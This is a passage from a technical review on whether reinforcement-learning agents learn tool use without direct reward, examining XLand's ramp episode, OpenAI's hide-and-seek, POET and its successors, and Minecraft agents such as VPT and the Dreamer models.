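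The chasm failures are less informative, because an agent that had learned to build ramps might still walk into a chasm if it expected to be able to climb out.

#### The rise in predicted value

Stooke and colleagues take the jump in the agent's value estimate, its prediction of discounted future reward, as a sign that the agent understood it had found a solution. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal now and staying there is worth about 100 points, and reaching it three seconds from now is worth about 80. An accurate estimate should therefore jump when the agent detects a short route to the pyramid.

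The estimate would rise whether or not the agent had planned the ramp. Suppose an agent is trying to make a ramp and has a 50% chance of reaching the pyramid in ten seconds. If we ignore later attempts, its estimate should be about 24 points before the throw and should still rise to about 80 once the slab is in place. To find signs of planning, we would need to check whether the estimate before the slab landed was higher than in a similar world with nothing to climb on. The paper doesn't make that comparison.

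The jump came when the purple pyramid was in view, so it is also not clear evidence that the agent recognised the slab as a ramp. In another case study from the same paper, which involved no ramp, the agent could earn reward in three ways and was on its way to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. When it saw a yellow sphere about 2.5 seconds in, its estimate for another option, putting the black pyramid near that sphere, increased dramatically, and it changed course. In training, an agent that saw its target could always reach it somehow, so seeing the purple pyramid might have raised the agent's estimate even without the slab.

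The team also reports that, ten seconds into the pyramid episode, the agent's internal activity looked much like its activity at the end of the yellow-sphere episode. They call this a "content" state. To compare such patterns, they used a Kohonen network, which places similar patterns close together on a map. They then checked which parts of the map matched each of ten properties, such as holding an object or being in a rewarding state. None of the ten was about ramps or routes. The resemblance is evidence that the agent registered success or expected it soon, which is notable because it never observes its reward, but it isn't evidence that the agent knew what the slab was for.

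#### Three cubes in an open room

A third case study makes the general habit more plausible. The agent is in a large open room with three cubes. Its goal is to have the black and yellow cubes each near the purple one but not near each other. The solution is to place the cubes in a line with purple in the middle.

The agent first brings all three cubes together. At about ten seconds it looks at the result, in which the black and yellow cubes are too close, and starts moving the cubes around. It keeps checking and rearranging them until, at around 50 seconds, it finds a working arrangement by chance. It looks at this arrangement and stops moving the cubes, although its value estimate remains low.

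Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent falls back on this when it can't work out a solution, playing with the objects and checking visually whether it has succeeded. The same fallback would explain much of the pyramid episode. The agent can't find a way up, so it moves things around until the situation improves. It would also explain why the throwing began only after the agent had moved around the red block.

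The pyramid task requires a further step that the cube task doesn't, though. Once the cubes form the right line, the agent has met its goal and only has to leave them alone. After the slab lands on the edge, the agent still has to use it to meet the goal. Climbing the slab needn't involve much insight, because the agent had walked up many ramps in training and the slab looked like one, but it is harder to explain why the agent froze the slab.

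#### Why did the agent freeze the slab?

The freeze is probably the best evidence that the agent recognised a use for the slab, because it took a separate command, which the agent issued while the slab was in a useful position. If the agent froze the slab to keep it from slipping during the climb, that counts as physical tool use, even if the slab landed there by luck.

But we don't know how often the agent freezes objects it has no use for. If it fires the gadget at most things it throws, it would eventually freeze a slab on a ledge. Training may also have taught it to freeze objects that are about to fall, since a goal can require that an object not touch a certain floor. No goal mentioned slabs, but a habit learned with spheres and cubes could easily extend to them.

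A lucky throw followed by recognition seems to fit the episode best. It explains the undirected throwing, the freeze and the failures on several floors, and it doesn't require an ability that the agent showed nowhere else. Planned construction has the least support. A general habit is still possible, because nobody has reported how the agent uses its gadget when it doesn't need a ramp.

If luck did play this part, it is misleading to say that the agents learned to build ramps. The agent's network didn't change during the test, and its memory lasted only for the episode, so it would have started the next episode no more likely to make a ramp than before. Training had given it a tendency to disturb objects when stuck and, perhaps, the ability to notice when the result was useful.

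### Experiments that would tell them apart

The most useful missing number is how often the agent's throws produce a usable ramp compared with random throws. A good comparison would be a scripted player that picks up nearby objects and throws them in random directions, as often and as hard as the trained agent does. A policy that picks all its actions at random would be a worse comparison because it would fail at walking and lifting as well as aiming. Counting usable ramps per throw, rather than successful episodes, would keep the agent's climbing skill from affecting the result.

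This comparison would not take many episodes. If 2% of random throws and 6% of the agent's throws produced a ramp, 1,000 throws by each player would produce about 20 ramps for the random player and 60 for the agent. At 24 throws an episode, each player would need about 42 episodes. For a study of hide-and-seek in XLand, Stooke and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each of 169 pairings of agents.

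The comparison could show that the agent aims, but it can't distinguish a lucky throw from a general habit, since neither involves aiming. To tell those two apart, the researchers could place slabs themselves, some leading up to the pyramid and others resting just as precariously on ledges that lead nowhere, and record which ones the agent freezes. They could also fire the gadget at random moments, as often as the agent normally would, instead of letting the agent control it. If the agent still reached the pyramid just as often, its timing hadn't mattered.

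Removing the slabs would also test planning. An agent that was planning a way up should switch to cubes, and carry or stack them where throwing doesn't work. Without the gadget, it should favour objects that stay in place on their own.

| Test | Planned construction | Lucky throw, then recognition | General habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count usable ramps per throw | More than the random thrower | About the same as the random thrower | About the same as the random thrower |
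| Offer useful and useless slabs | Freezes the useful ones more | Freezes the useful ones more | Freezes both about equally |
| Fire the gadget at random moments | Fewer successes | Fewer successes | Little change |
| Remove the slabs | Switches to other objects and places them deliberately | Success falls about as much as for the random thrower | Success falls about as much as for the random thrower |

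The researchers would need to repeat these tests in many worlds with different ledge heights and object positions. In a single world, an agent could beat the random thrower without planning, by following a fixed routine that happened to suit the starting arrangement.

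## Do competition and self-generated environments such as POET's produce tool use?

Competition produced tool use in at least one environment, OpenAI's hide-and-seek. Agents whose reward depended only on who could see whom learned to build shelters out of boxes and drag ramps up to walls. POET, which generates new terrain for a simulated walker, produced unusual gaits but no physical tool use, because the walker has no objects to move.

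Hide-and-seek and POET both create automatic curricula. In hide-and-seek, new challenges come from opponents that keep improving, whereas POET creates them by changing the environment.

### A reward for staying out of sight

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams of one to three players into a simulated world with three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. A player can move, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Once a team locks an object, the other team can't unlock it.

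An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, when the seekers can't move and no agent receives a reward. On each later step, the hiders gain a point if they are all hidden and lose a point if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty of 10 points for straying too far outside the play area.

The reward depends only on the outcome, with no term for boxes, ramps or shelters. Whether a player needs a tool to get the reward depends on its opponents. For example, a hider can escape clumsy seekers by running away, without using a tool.

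The discount factor of 0.998 also made preparation worthwhile. At the start of an episode, a point earned just after the preparation phase is worth 0.998<sup>96</sup>, or about 0.83, of an immediate point. With XLand's discount factor of 0.99, it would be worth about 0.38.

### What each of the six phases added

At first the hiders crudely run away and the seekers chase them. A hider may end up behind a box, but it doesn't arrange anything.

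After about 25 million episodes, the hiders start to build shelters. During the preparation phase, they push boxes together or against a wall, then lock them. The boxes block the seekers' view and their way in. This fits the permissive definition of tool use because the hiders move the boxes to stay hidden, though some biologists might not call it tool use, since a shelter resembles an animal's mound.

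About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learn to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in. This resembles XLand's pyramid episode but is much better evidence, because the seeker fetches the ramp before climbing it, and Baker and colleagues tracked how far the ramps moved over three training runs rather than relying on one video. However, the designers supplied finished ramps, so the seekers had to find a use for a ramp but didn't have to make one out of a slab.

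The hiders find a defence after only another 10 million episodes. Before building, they drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. This is better described as a new use for grabbing and locking than as a new tool, because the hiders only keep the ramps out of the seekers' reach.

After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers found a way round the defence, although Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end there. A seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, walks up the ramp onto the box, and rides the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" combines two objects in sequence and uses the box as a vehicle.

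Finally, the hiders learn to lock all the boxes before they build. This extends the ramp defence to boxes but isn't a new kind of tool use. It doesn't always work, and the hiders' average reward keeps falling after they discover it, probably because teams of one or two often run out of time to lock everything.

Changing the game produced further uses. In one variant, the seekers earned points by collecting food and the hiders lost points when they did. The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and fenced them in with long boxes, although the researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food. When a penalty discouraged hiders from going near the walls at any time in the episode, they held a long box and pushed the seekers with it. This is probably the clearest tool use in the paper, because the hider holds one object and moves something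 else with it, which would count even under the definitions that exclude standing on a cube.

In another variant, hiders also earned points for eating food that kept reappearing at random places in a central square. They built a fort large enough to enclose the square when the square's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, but when the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort around themselves.

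### How much training did this take?

The default agents needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, and 34 hours on OpenAI's distributed system to reach the ramp defence. Box surfing appeared after 380 million episodes, or about 91 billion steps at 240 steps an episode.

Tool use depended on the training setup as well as on practice. Each update to the network used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Training also worked with batches of 32,000 but never converged with 16,000 or 8,000. During training, the team gave the part of the network that predicts future reward a full view of the world, although the agents could see only what was in their own line of sight. Without this full view, agents trained with the same amount of computing never progressed beyond using ramps.

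These failures are a reason to be cautious about negative results in other environments. If researchers had stopped at 90 million episodes, or trained with a quarter of the batch size, they might have concluded that seekers don't learn to use ramps.

### Did the skills carry over to other tasks?

Baker and colleagues designed five single-agent tests that used the same actions and kinds of object as hide-and-seek. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents starting from scratch and agents trained on an intrinsic reward for reaching rarely visited states. The tests mostly measured learning speed rather than zero-shot performance, because the agents kept training on each new task. The exception was counting, for which the team froze the policy network and trained only a new output on top of it.

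| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Predict how many boxes went each way after they disappear behind walls | Slightly worse than the intrinsic reward |
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an unknown order, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
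| Construction From Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slower learning |

Hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes putting boxes between themselves and the seekers, but surprisingly this didn't help them put boxes around a cylinder in the shelter test. Agents from the first phase of hide-and-seek, before any shelter building, also did about as well on the two building tests as agents from later phases.

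Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse, and that the gains came from better ways of representing the world. That seems plausible. The tests don't rule out that the agents had a general grasp of what a box can do, since the team reset the network's last layer and the reward was new. But such a grasp should have sped up learning to build a shelter.

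### Randomness in the training worlds

In an appendix to the hide-and-seek paper, Baker and colleagues varied how much of the world changed between episodes and counted the phases the agents reached. This experiment comes closer than most studies to testing whether variety in training matters.

| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
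| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps new strategies emerge, even though it gives the agents more kinds of situations to learn. The overall pattern fits that conclusion, but the individual rows fit it less clearly.

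With random walls, the agents reached all six phases even when the teams and boxes did not vary (every team had one player, and every world had seven boxes of fixed shapes). Removing the walls made a large difference, but it both reduced variety and made shelters harder to build, since hiders need fewer boxes when they can build against a wall.

The team-size comparison has a similar problem. Without walls, varied teams reached four phases and single players reached two. But the varied teams included teams of three, which can move more boxes in the 96 preparation steps. In the main experiment, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

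A simpler world that the team built for illustration suggests that having walls may matter more than varying them. Its interior walls stayed in place, and only the doors moved between episodes. With two boxes and one ramp, the agents still learned to chase, build shelters, use the ramp and defend against it. A cleaner test would change only whether the layout varied and keep the numbers of walls, boxes and players the same. The table has no two rows that make this comparison, and it doesn't give the number of training runs for each row.

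The number of phases also doesn't measure how many ways the agents used tools, because less varied training led to fewer phases but also to a use that isn't among the six. In two of the narrower settings, the hiders ran away while holding boxes as movable shields. Baker and colleagues call this less sophisticated than building a shelter, but it is arguably a purer case of tool use. The hider holds an object and controls its position to block a line of sight, which is close to what St. Amant and Horton meant by mediating a flow of information.

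### How POET generates its own terrain

The POET algorithm doesn't need an opponent. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on a two-dimensional walker, a body on two legs with motors at the hips and knees. The walker has to cross a course that can contain stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. Its reward at each step is

$$130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\text{angle} - 0.00035 \times \text{torque}$$

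where Δ*x* is forward movement, Δangle is the change in the tilt of the body, and torque measures motor effort. A fall costs 100 points and ends the episode. An environment counts as solved if the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

POET keeps a list of environments, each paired with its own walker. The list starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

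1. It mutates environments whose walkers already score at least 200, by randomly changing settings such as the height of the stumps or the width of the gaps.
2. It tries a copy of the parent environment's walker in each new environment. If the walker scores below 50, the environment is too hard, and above 300 it is too easy. POET discards both kinds and favours environments unlike those it already has. When the list is full, the oldest environments drop out.
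3. It trains each walker in its own environment.
4. At intervals, it tries walkers from other environments in each environment. If a newcomer does better than the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the newcomer takes over.

For the training step, Wang and colleagues used evolution strategies, a method that makes many small random changes to a network and moves it towards the ones that score well. If θ stands for the network's settings and *E*(θ) for its score, one update is

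$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

where each ε<sub>i</sub> is a random change, σ sets its size, α sets the size of the update, and *n* was 512. A change that scores well pulls the network further in its direction. If all 512 versions of a walker stop at the edge of a gap, the update contains little information about how to cross it.

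### Direct training and hand-made curricula did worse

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on each of five difficult environments that POET had created and solved. They used the same evolution strategies, with five runs per environment and up to 16,000 updates per run. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. The walkers typically learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

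The next comparison used a hand-made curriculum. A walker started on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, every obstacle setting had an equal chance of staying the same or moving one step closer to the target environment. The walker got as many updates as POET had used on the target and its ancestors. Walkers trained this way often solved targets at the lowest of three difficulty levels but fell well short on the harder ones.

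To test whether transferring walkers between environments mattered, the team ran POET without transfers. In these runs, POET solved no environments at the highest difficulty level. In the ordinary runs, about half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts per run succeeded.

One transfer shows how an apparently unrelated environment can help. A walker on flat ground learned to shuffle without fully standing up. POET then created a child environment with small stumps, where walking this way led to repeated trips, and over several hundred iterations the child's walker learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, a copy of it replaced the walker on the flat ground. After 3,000 iterations there, the upright walker scored 349, while one that had kept the old gait scored 309.

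These comparisons favour POET because they used environments that it had already solved. Nobody tested whether POET could reach environments that the hand-made curriculum had solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The results show that direct training misses some solutions that POET finds, but not that POET is better for any given target.

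### What Enhanced POET added

The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, so it eventually ran out of new ones. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman et al., 2020) replaced the list of obstacle settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. POET can add to the network over time, so the terrain can become more intricate.

They also needed a new way to decide whether an environment was different enough to keep. Their measure ranks all the walkers by how well they do in an environment and treats the environment as novel if the ranking is unusual. A walker that keeps one leg raised might rank last on flat ground, where the gait wastes energy, but first among high stumps. The measure doesn't refer to stumps or slopes, so in principle it would also work in a world of boxes. It needed about 82% more computation than the hand-written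 measure to get comparable results on the original obstacles.

A third change made transfers harder by requiring a newcomer to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step. Transfers replaced residents in about 22% of attempts, down from 50%, and the system produced equally varied and difficult environments with about 80% of the computation. Many of the original POET's transfers therefore probably resulted from lucky scores rather than real improvements.

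Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting environments that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far and that the system later solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's was still rising at 60,000. They repeated the earlier comparisons on 15 environments from five runs, this time with a second training algorithm and a curriculum that gradually raised the ground from flat to its final shape. Both direct training and the curriculum did significantly worse than POET on environments from the middle and end of the runs.

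POET's walkers learned to cross ground resembling a dried lava flow and to brace for landing after a long fall. This shows that changing terrain can lead agents to use the same four motors in new ways. It isn't physical tool use, though, because a stump is part of the ground, and the walker can't pick it up, push it or place it somewhere else. More terrain of this kind would not have given the walker anything it could move.

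### Successors with objects

PINSKY applies POET's method to video games that contain keys, doors and monsters. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, used it to generate levels of dZelda, a simple game in which the player has to take a key to a door without being killed. PINSKY keeps a new level only if a player making random moves can't win it but a search program can.

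Dharna and colleagues don't describe any of their agents' behavior as tool use, although carrying a key to a door somewhat resembles it. The agents received the game's standard rewards for picking up the key, reaching the door and killing monsters. Picking up the key would be interesting if it weren't rewarded directly. The sword is an even weaker case, because it comes with the attack command and the agent never has to pick it up or find a use for it.

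The team also tried a reward that didn't name the key or the monsters:

$$R = \begin{cases}1-\dfrac{n}{500} & \text{if the agent wins}\\[4pt] \dfrac{n}{500}-1 & \text{if it dies}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *n* is the number of moves the agent made, so winning in 50 moves earns 0.9. Agents solved 90% and 83% of the playable single-door levels in two runs with this reward, compared with 64% in one run with the standard reward. In levels with several doors, the share solved rose from 12.7% to 29%.

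Although fetching the key earned no reward in these later runs, the agents did it because they couldn't win otherwise. But the game program gives the key only one function, so fetching it is closer to crafting from a menu in Minecraft than to finding a new use for a box.

The improvement also suggests that rewarding intermediate steps can interfere with learning to win. Under the standard reward, an agent could earn more by killing monsters than by winning, and one agent took the key, killed a monster and then swung its sword indefinitely. A follow-up, *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022), reports as a preliminary result that dZelda agents prioritize killing monsters over winning.

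*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) allows a much wider range of objects. A language model proposes each new task and writes the code for its world and reward. One example task is to kick a ball at a moving target, with a reward when the ball hits. The robot in the paper's demonstrations has only six commands: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right and jump. It can't grab anything, so it would have to use objects by pushing them or climbing on them.

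The language model in such a system writes a new reward for each task, so tool use may be rewarded in some tasks and not in others. In the ball example, the reward explicitly refers to the tool's contact with its target. Determining whether OMNI-EPIC rewarded tool use therefore requires the reward code for the particular task as well as a description of the method. The language model could also put a human idea into the task itself, for example by proposing a crate beside a ledge, even if the robot still had to learn how to use the crate.

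Some systems vary opponents and environments together. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes one called MAESTRO, which he tested on laser tag and car racing. A similar system in a world with loose boxes and ramps would be a better test of tool use.

### Why stepping stones help

As in XLand, training can strengthen only what an agent already does occasionally. Suppose that a tool use requires four steps and that an untrained agent has a 1% chance of getting each one right. If only the full sequence earns a reward, the agent succeeds once in

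$$\left(\frac{1}{0.01}\right)^4 = 100{,}000{,}000$$

attempts on average. Now suppose that easier tasks reward each step separately, and that the agent keeps what it has learned. It then needs about 100 attempts to stumble on each step, or 400 in all, plus whatever practice it takes to make each step reliable. Real skills don't divide up this neatly, but the example shows why the route to a task can matter more than the amount of practice on it.

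A designer could provide these easier tasks by hand, but it is hard to know which ones will help. Few people would think of putting stumps in front of a walker to improve how it moves on flat ground. POET discovered this without predicting it, by running many environments at once and testing whether a walker from one did better in another.

Opponents create stepping stones in a different way, by changing which skills are worth having. Ramps are of little use to a seeker while the hiders are in the open. Once the hiders shut themselves in a shelter, seekers have a reason to learn to climb ramps, because doing so can earn them points they couldn't get before. The hiders then have a reason to learn to take the ramps away.

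The evidence that agents need the earlier stages to reach the later ones is stronger in POET than in hide-and-seek. Wang and colleagues tried training walkers directly on the hard environments, and the walkers couldn't learn them. The comparable test in hide-and-seek would be to train new seekers from scratch against expert hiders. Baker and colleagues don't report such a test, so the six phases show the order in which strategies appeared, but not whether each was necessary for the next.

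### Why no curriculum can get around the simulator

A curriculum can make an unlikely behaviour common, but it can't make an impossible one happen. The probability of a particular episode is

$$P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t})\;T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where *P*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) is the chance of the starting arrangement, π is the agent's policy given what it has observed, and *T* is the simulator's rule for what happens next. Training changes π. A curriculum changes the starting arrangements, and in POET the shape of the ground, but only within what the generator can produce. If a use needs a step for which *T* is zero, its probability is zero however long training lasts.

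POET's walker has a fixed body, so some gaps are too wide for it to cross under any policy. Wang and colleagues expect even Enhanced POET to run out of new terrain that the walker can physically cross.

Box surfing shows that the simulator's rules can also allow behavior its designers didn't have in mind. A person standing on a box can't move it by pulling on it, because the forces between the person and the box cancel out. In hide-and-seek, the move command pushes a player even when it isn't touching the ground, so a player holding the box under its feet moves the box too. If the command had worked only on the ground, more training would not have taught the seekers to ride boxes this way.

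When one method is ruled out, another may still achieve the same thing. In the simpler world with fixed interior walls, players could lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders couldn't use their usual defence of locking the ramp. Instead, they learned to drag it into their room and then block the doors with boxes.

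## Is tool use by trained Minecraft agents unrewarded?

Tool use by trained Minecraft agents is mostly rewarded. The agents do learn to make pickaxes and dig with them, but in the best-known cases the designers rewarded them for each pickaxe, trained them on recordings of people making pickaxes, or did both.

Three agents provide most of the evidence. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe an OpenAI agent that first imitated video of human players and then went through reinforcement learning. DreamerV3 learned without any human play. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from recorded human play, as Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*,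 report. (Bowen Baker also led the hide-and-seek study, and Danijar Hafner led both Dreamer projects.)

### From logs to a diamond

A Minecraft player starts with no tools but can break trees into logs by hand. The player turns the logs into planks, then uses planks to make sticks and a crafting table, a workbench that is placed on the ground. At the table, the player can make a wooden pickaxe from planks and sticks.

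Each pickaxe can then mine the material for the next one. The wooden pickaxe breaks stone into cobblestone, which is used to make a furnace and a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, which the furnace smelts into ingots for an iron pickaxe. The iron pickaxe can mine diamonds, and three diamonds and two sticks make a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues found that experienced players took a median of 1.2 minutes to make wooden tools and 2.3 minutes to make stone ones. A diamond pickaxe usually took them more than 20 minutes.

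Digging with a pickaxe is physical tool use by all the definitions discussed earlier. The tool also makes a difference, since breaking stone by hand yields no cobblestone. But Minecraft's programmers decided in advance what a pickaxe is, which recipe makes it and which blocks it can mine. An agent can discover what a pickaxe is for, but it can't invent the pickaxe. XLand had no rule that made a slab into a ramp, so using one as a ramp was arguably more inventive.

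Having an item doesn't prove that the agent used the right tool to get it. *EviCraft* (2026), a benchmark with 22 survival milestones, accounts for agents that skip a step by taking items from village chests. Hafner and colleagues tested a version of VPT trained only by imitation. It collected cobblestone in 6.9% of episodes, although it never made a wooden pickaxe, and it got some of its materials from chests and exploding monsters.

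### Crafting with one command or with a mouse

DreamerV3 crafts an item with a single command. VPT and Dreamer 4 have to open a menu, move a cursor and drag materials into the right slots, or find the item in a recipe book. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) uses a similar keyboard-and-mouse interface, so this harder way of crafting is still in use.

The interface matters because an untrained agent has to carry out a recipe by chance before a reward can reinforce that behavior. If an agent picks at random from 25 commands while standing at a crafting table with the right materials, it will make a wooden pickaxe after about 25 tries on average. With a mouse, it would have to make a series of correct movements and clicks.

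With the human interface, even chopping wood is very unlikely to happen by chance. An agent facing a tree must hold the attack key for 60 consecutive steps, or three seconds, to get one log. If it presses the key at random half the time, its chance of doing this on any one attempt is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 9 \times 10^{-19}.$$

DreamerV3 avoids this problem too, because its version of the game doesn't require such a long, unbroken key press. The comparison below includes the other changes.

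| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play used in training | About 70,000 hours of web video, plus recordings by paid players | None | 2,541 hours of recordings by paid players |
| Practice in the game | About 1.4 million ten-minute episodes | 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours | None |
| Reward | Points for 15 kinds of item, more for later ones | One point for each of 12 items, plus small rewards for health | A yes-or-no reward for each of 20 tasks |
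| Crafting | Mouse and keyboard | One command | Mouse and keyboard |
| Changes to the game | Few; the agent can't type arbitrary text | Easier block breaking and jumping; episode ends at death | Follows VPT's test setup |
| Test episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

These scores are now dated, and they aren't a fair ranking of the three methods. For example, VPT had far more practice than DreamerV3, and Dreamer 4 had none in the real game.

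### VPT copied people first and earned rewards later

Web videos show what happened in a game but not which keys the player pressed. So Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while the game recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. The network correctly inferred 90.6% of key presses in contractor recordings it hadn't trained on. It then labelled the 70,000 hours of video, and a second network learned to predict the player's next action from earlier frames alone. This method, called behavioural cloning, involves no reward.

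The resulting agent could chop trees, make planks and occasionally make a crafting table. It averaged 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It made wooden and stone tools only after further training on about 420 hours of play in which contractors built a simple house. Many of those contractors had started by making a wooden pickaxe and then mining stone for better tools. The agent therefore learned to make its first pickaxes by copying people, without any reward.

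Reinforcement learning took the agent further along the sequence. Baker and colleagues designed the reward by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe. They rewarded the diamonds and sticks it requires, then the iron pickaxe that mines the diamonds, and so on down to logs. They also rewarded coal and torches, which they expected to be useful. A wooden or stone pickaxe earned 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. An agent that collected the full rewarded quantity of every item before the first diamond would get 24 points.

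The team ran this stage from several starting points, which helps to separate the effects of copying and reward:

- An agent with a randomly initialised network earned almost nothing and never learned to gather logs reliably. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves.
- An agent that started from the general imitation model earned about 13 points. It learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but not to smelt the ore.
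- An agent that had also imitated videos of the early game earned about 25 points and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes.

The last of these made iron pickaxes in more than 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal and time limit did so in 57% and 15% of episodes, but they made a diamond pickaxe more often, in 12%.

Training also penalised the agent for deviating from the imitation model's behaviour. Without this penalty, the early-game agent learned only to get logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think that it forgot the later skills before it could earn any reward with them. The penalty's weight started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds, so it was still about 0.03 at the end.

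Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences are large. Copying seems to have supplied the first successes, and the rewards then made them reliable. VPT's final tool use therefore can't usefully be called unrewarded. The agent earned rewards for the pickaxe and the cobblestone, but not for using the pickaxe to dig the cobblestone. However, it had thousands of hours of video showing people doing that.

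### DreamerV3 had no demonstrations but many milestones

Of the trained Minecraft agents, DreamerV3 most plausibly discovered tool use on its own, since it learned without recordings of people or instructions. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy on short sequences that the model generates.

Hafner and colleagues gave their agent a detailed reward. In each episode, it earned one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items: the first three pickaxes, the crafting table, the furnace, and seven materials ranging from logs to diamonds. It also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each one it recovered. Its inputs included the largest number of each item it had held so far, so it could tell which milestones it had reached.

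All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but at the end of training only about one episode in 250 produced one. The average score was 9.1 points, compared with 5.1 to 7.1 for three older algorithms trained with the same reward. The better of these got as far as the iron pickaxe, so tool use here didn't depend on a world model.

Hafner and colleagues say that DreamerV3 collected diamonds without human data or curricula. The agent indeed had no changing sequence of training tasks, but the list of milestones served much the same purpose as a curriculum. It broke a very long task into short ones, and whoever wrote it already knew the recipes. People supplied these intermediate tasks in Minecraft, whereas they emerged from competition in hide-and-seek and from transfers in POET.

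Making a pickaxe and digging with it fall under two different training histories from earlier. DreamerV3's agent earned a milestone reward for making a pickaxe, so that can't count as unrewarded tool use. Digging with it was tool use under an outcome reward, on a task that practically requires the tool. The agent earned a point for cobblestone however it got it, and had to learn for itself that it could get some by hitting stone with the pickaxe. It seems fair to call this discovery, though the milestone reward had already given the agent a reason to carry a pickaxe.

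VPT shows that an agent can learn to make a tool for the reward without learning to use it. Its training rewarded torches because they light up caves and keep monsters from appearing, but the trained agent rarely placed them.

DreamerV3's result would be much more informative if the agent were also trained with the three pickaxes removed from the list of milestones and the other nine kept. If it still made pickaxes, it would be making them purely for what they can do.

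This would probably be difficult because of the discount factor. DreamerV3 used 0.997, so a reward more than a minute or two away counts for very little. Dreamer 4's average times to reach each item give a rough idea of the delays.

| Pickaxe | Next item that requires it | Approximate delay | Value of one point after that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | Cobblestone | 36 seconds (720 steps) | 0.997<sup>720</sup> ≈ 0.11 |
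| Stone | Iron ore | 3.2 minutes (3,840 steps) | 0.997<sup>3,840</sup> ≈ 0.00001 |
| Iron | Diamond | 7.4 minutes (8,880 steps) | 0.997<sup>8,880</sup> ≈ 0.000000000003 |

On these figures, an agent might still learn to make the wooden pickaxe to get cobblestone. It is doubtful that it would learn to make the stone one, and a future diamond would give it practically no reason to make the iron one. This is only a guess, since DreamerV3 may well have been quicker than Dreamer 4 and a higher discount factor would help. But it suggests that the milestone rewards did more than speed up a discovery the agent would have made anyway.

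### Dreamer 4 had rewards, examples and instructions

Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. Hafner and colleagues trained a world model on recordings that OpenAI had made for VPT, teaching it to predict the next images from the player's actions. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and a network to predict rewards. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, where it received predicted rewards instead of real ones.

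Its reward was the most explicit of the three. The 20 tasks included placing a crafting table, opening a furnace, making each of the first three pickaxes and, as separate tasks, *using* each of them.

In the test, the agent also followed a fixed list of 25 instructions, which began with collecting 10 logs and crafting 20 planks and continued through each tool to the diamond. The instructions included crafting and placing a new table before making each pickaxe, so the agent didn't need to think of bringing the old one.

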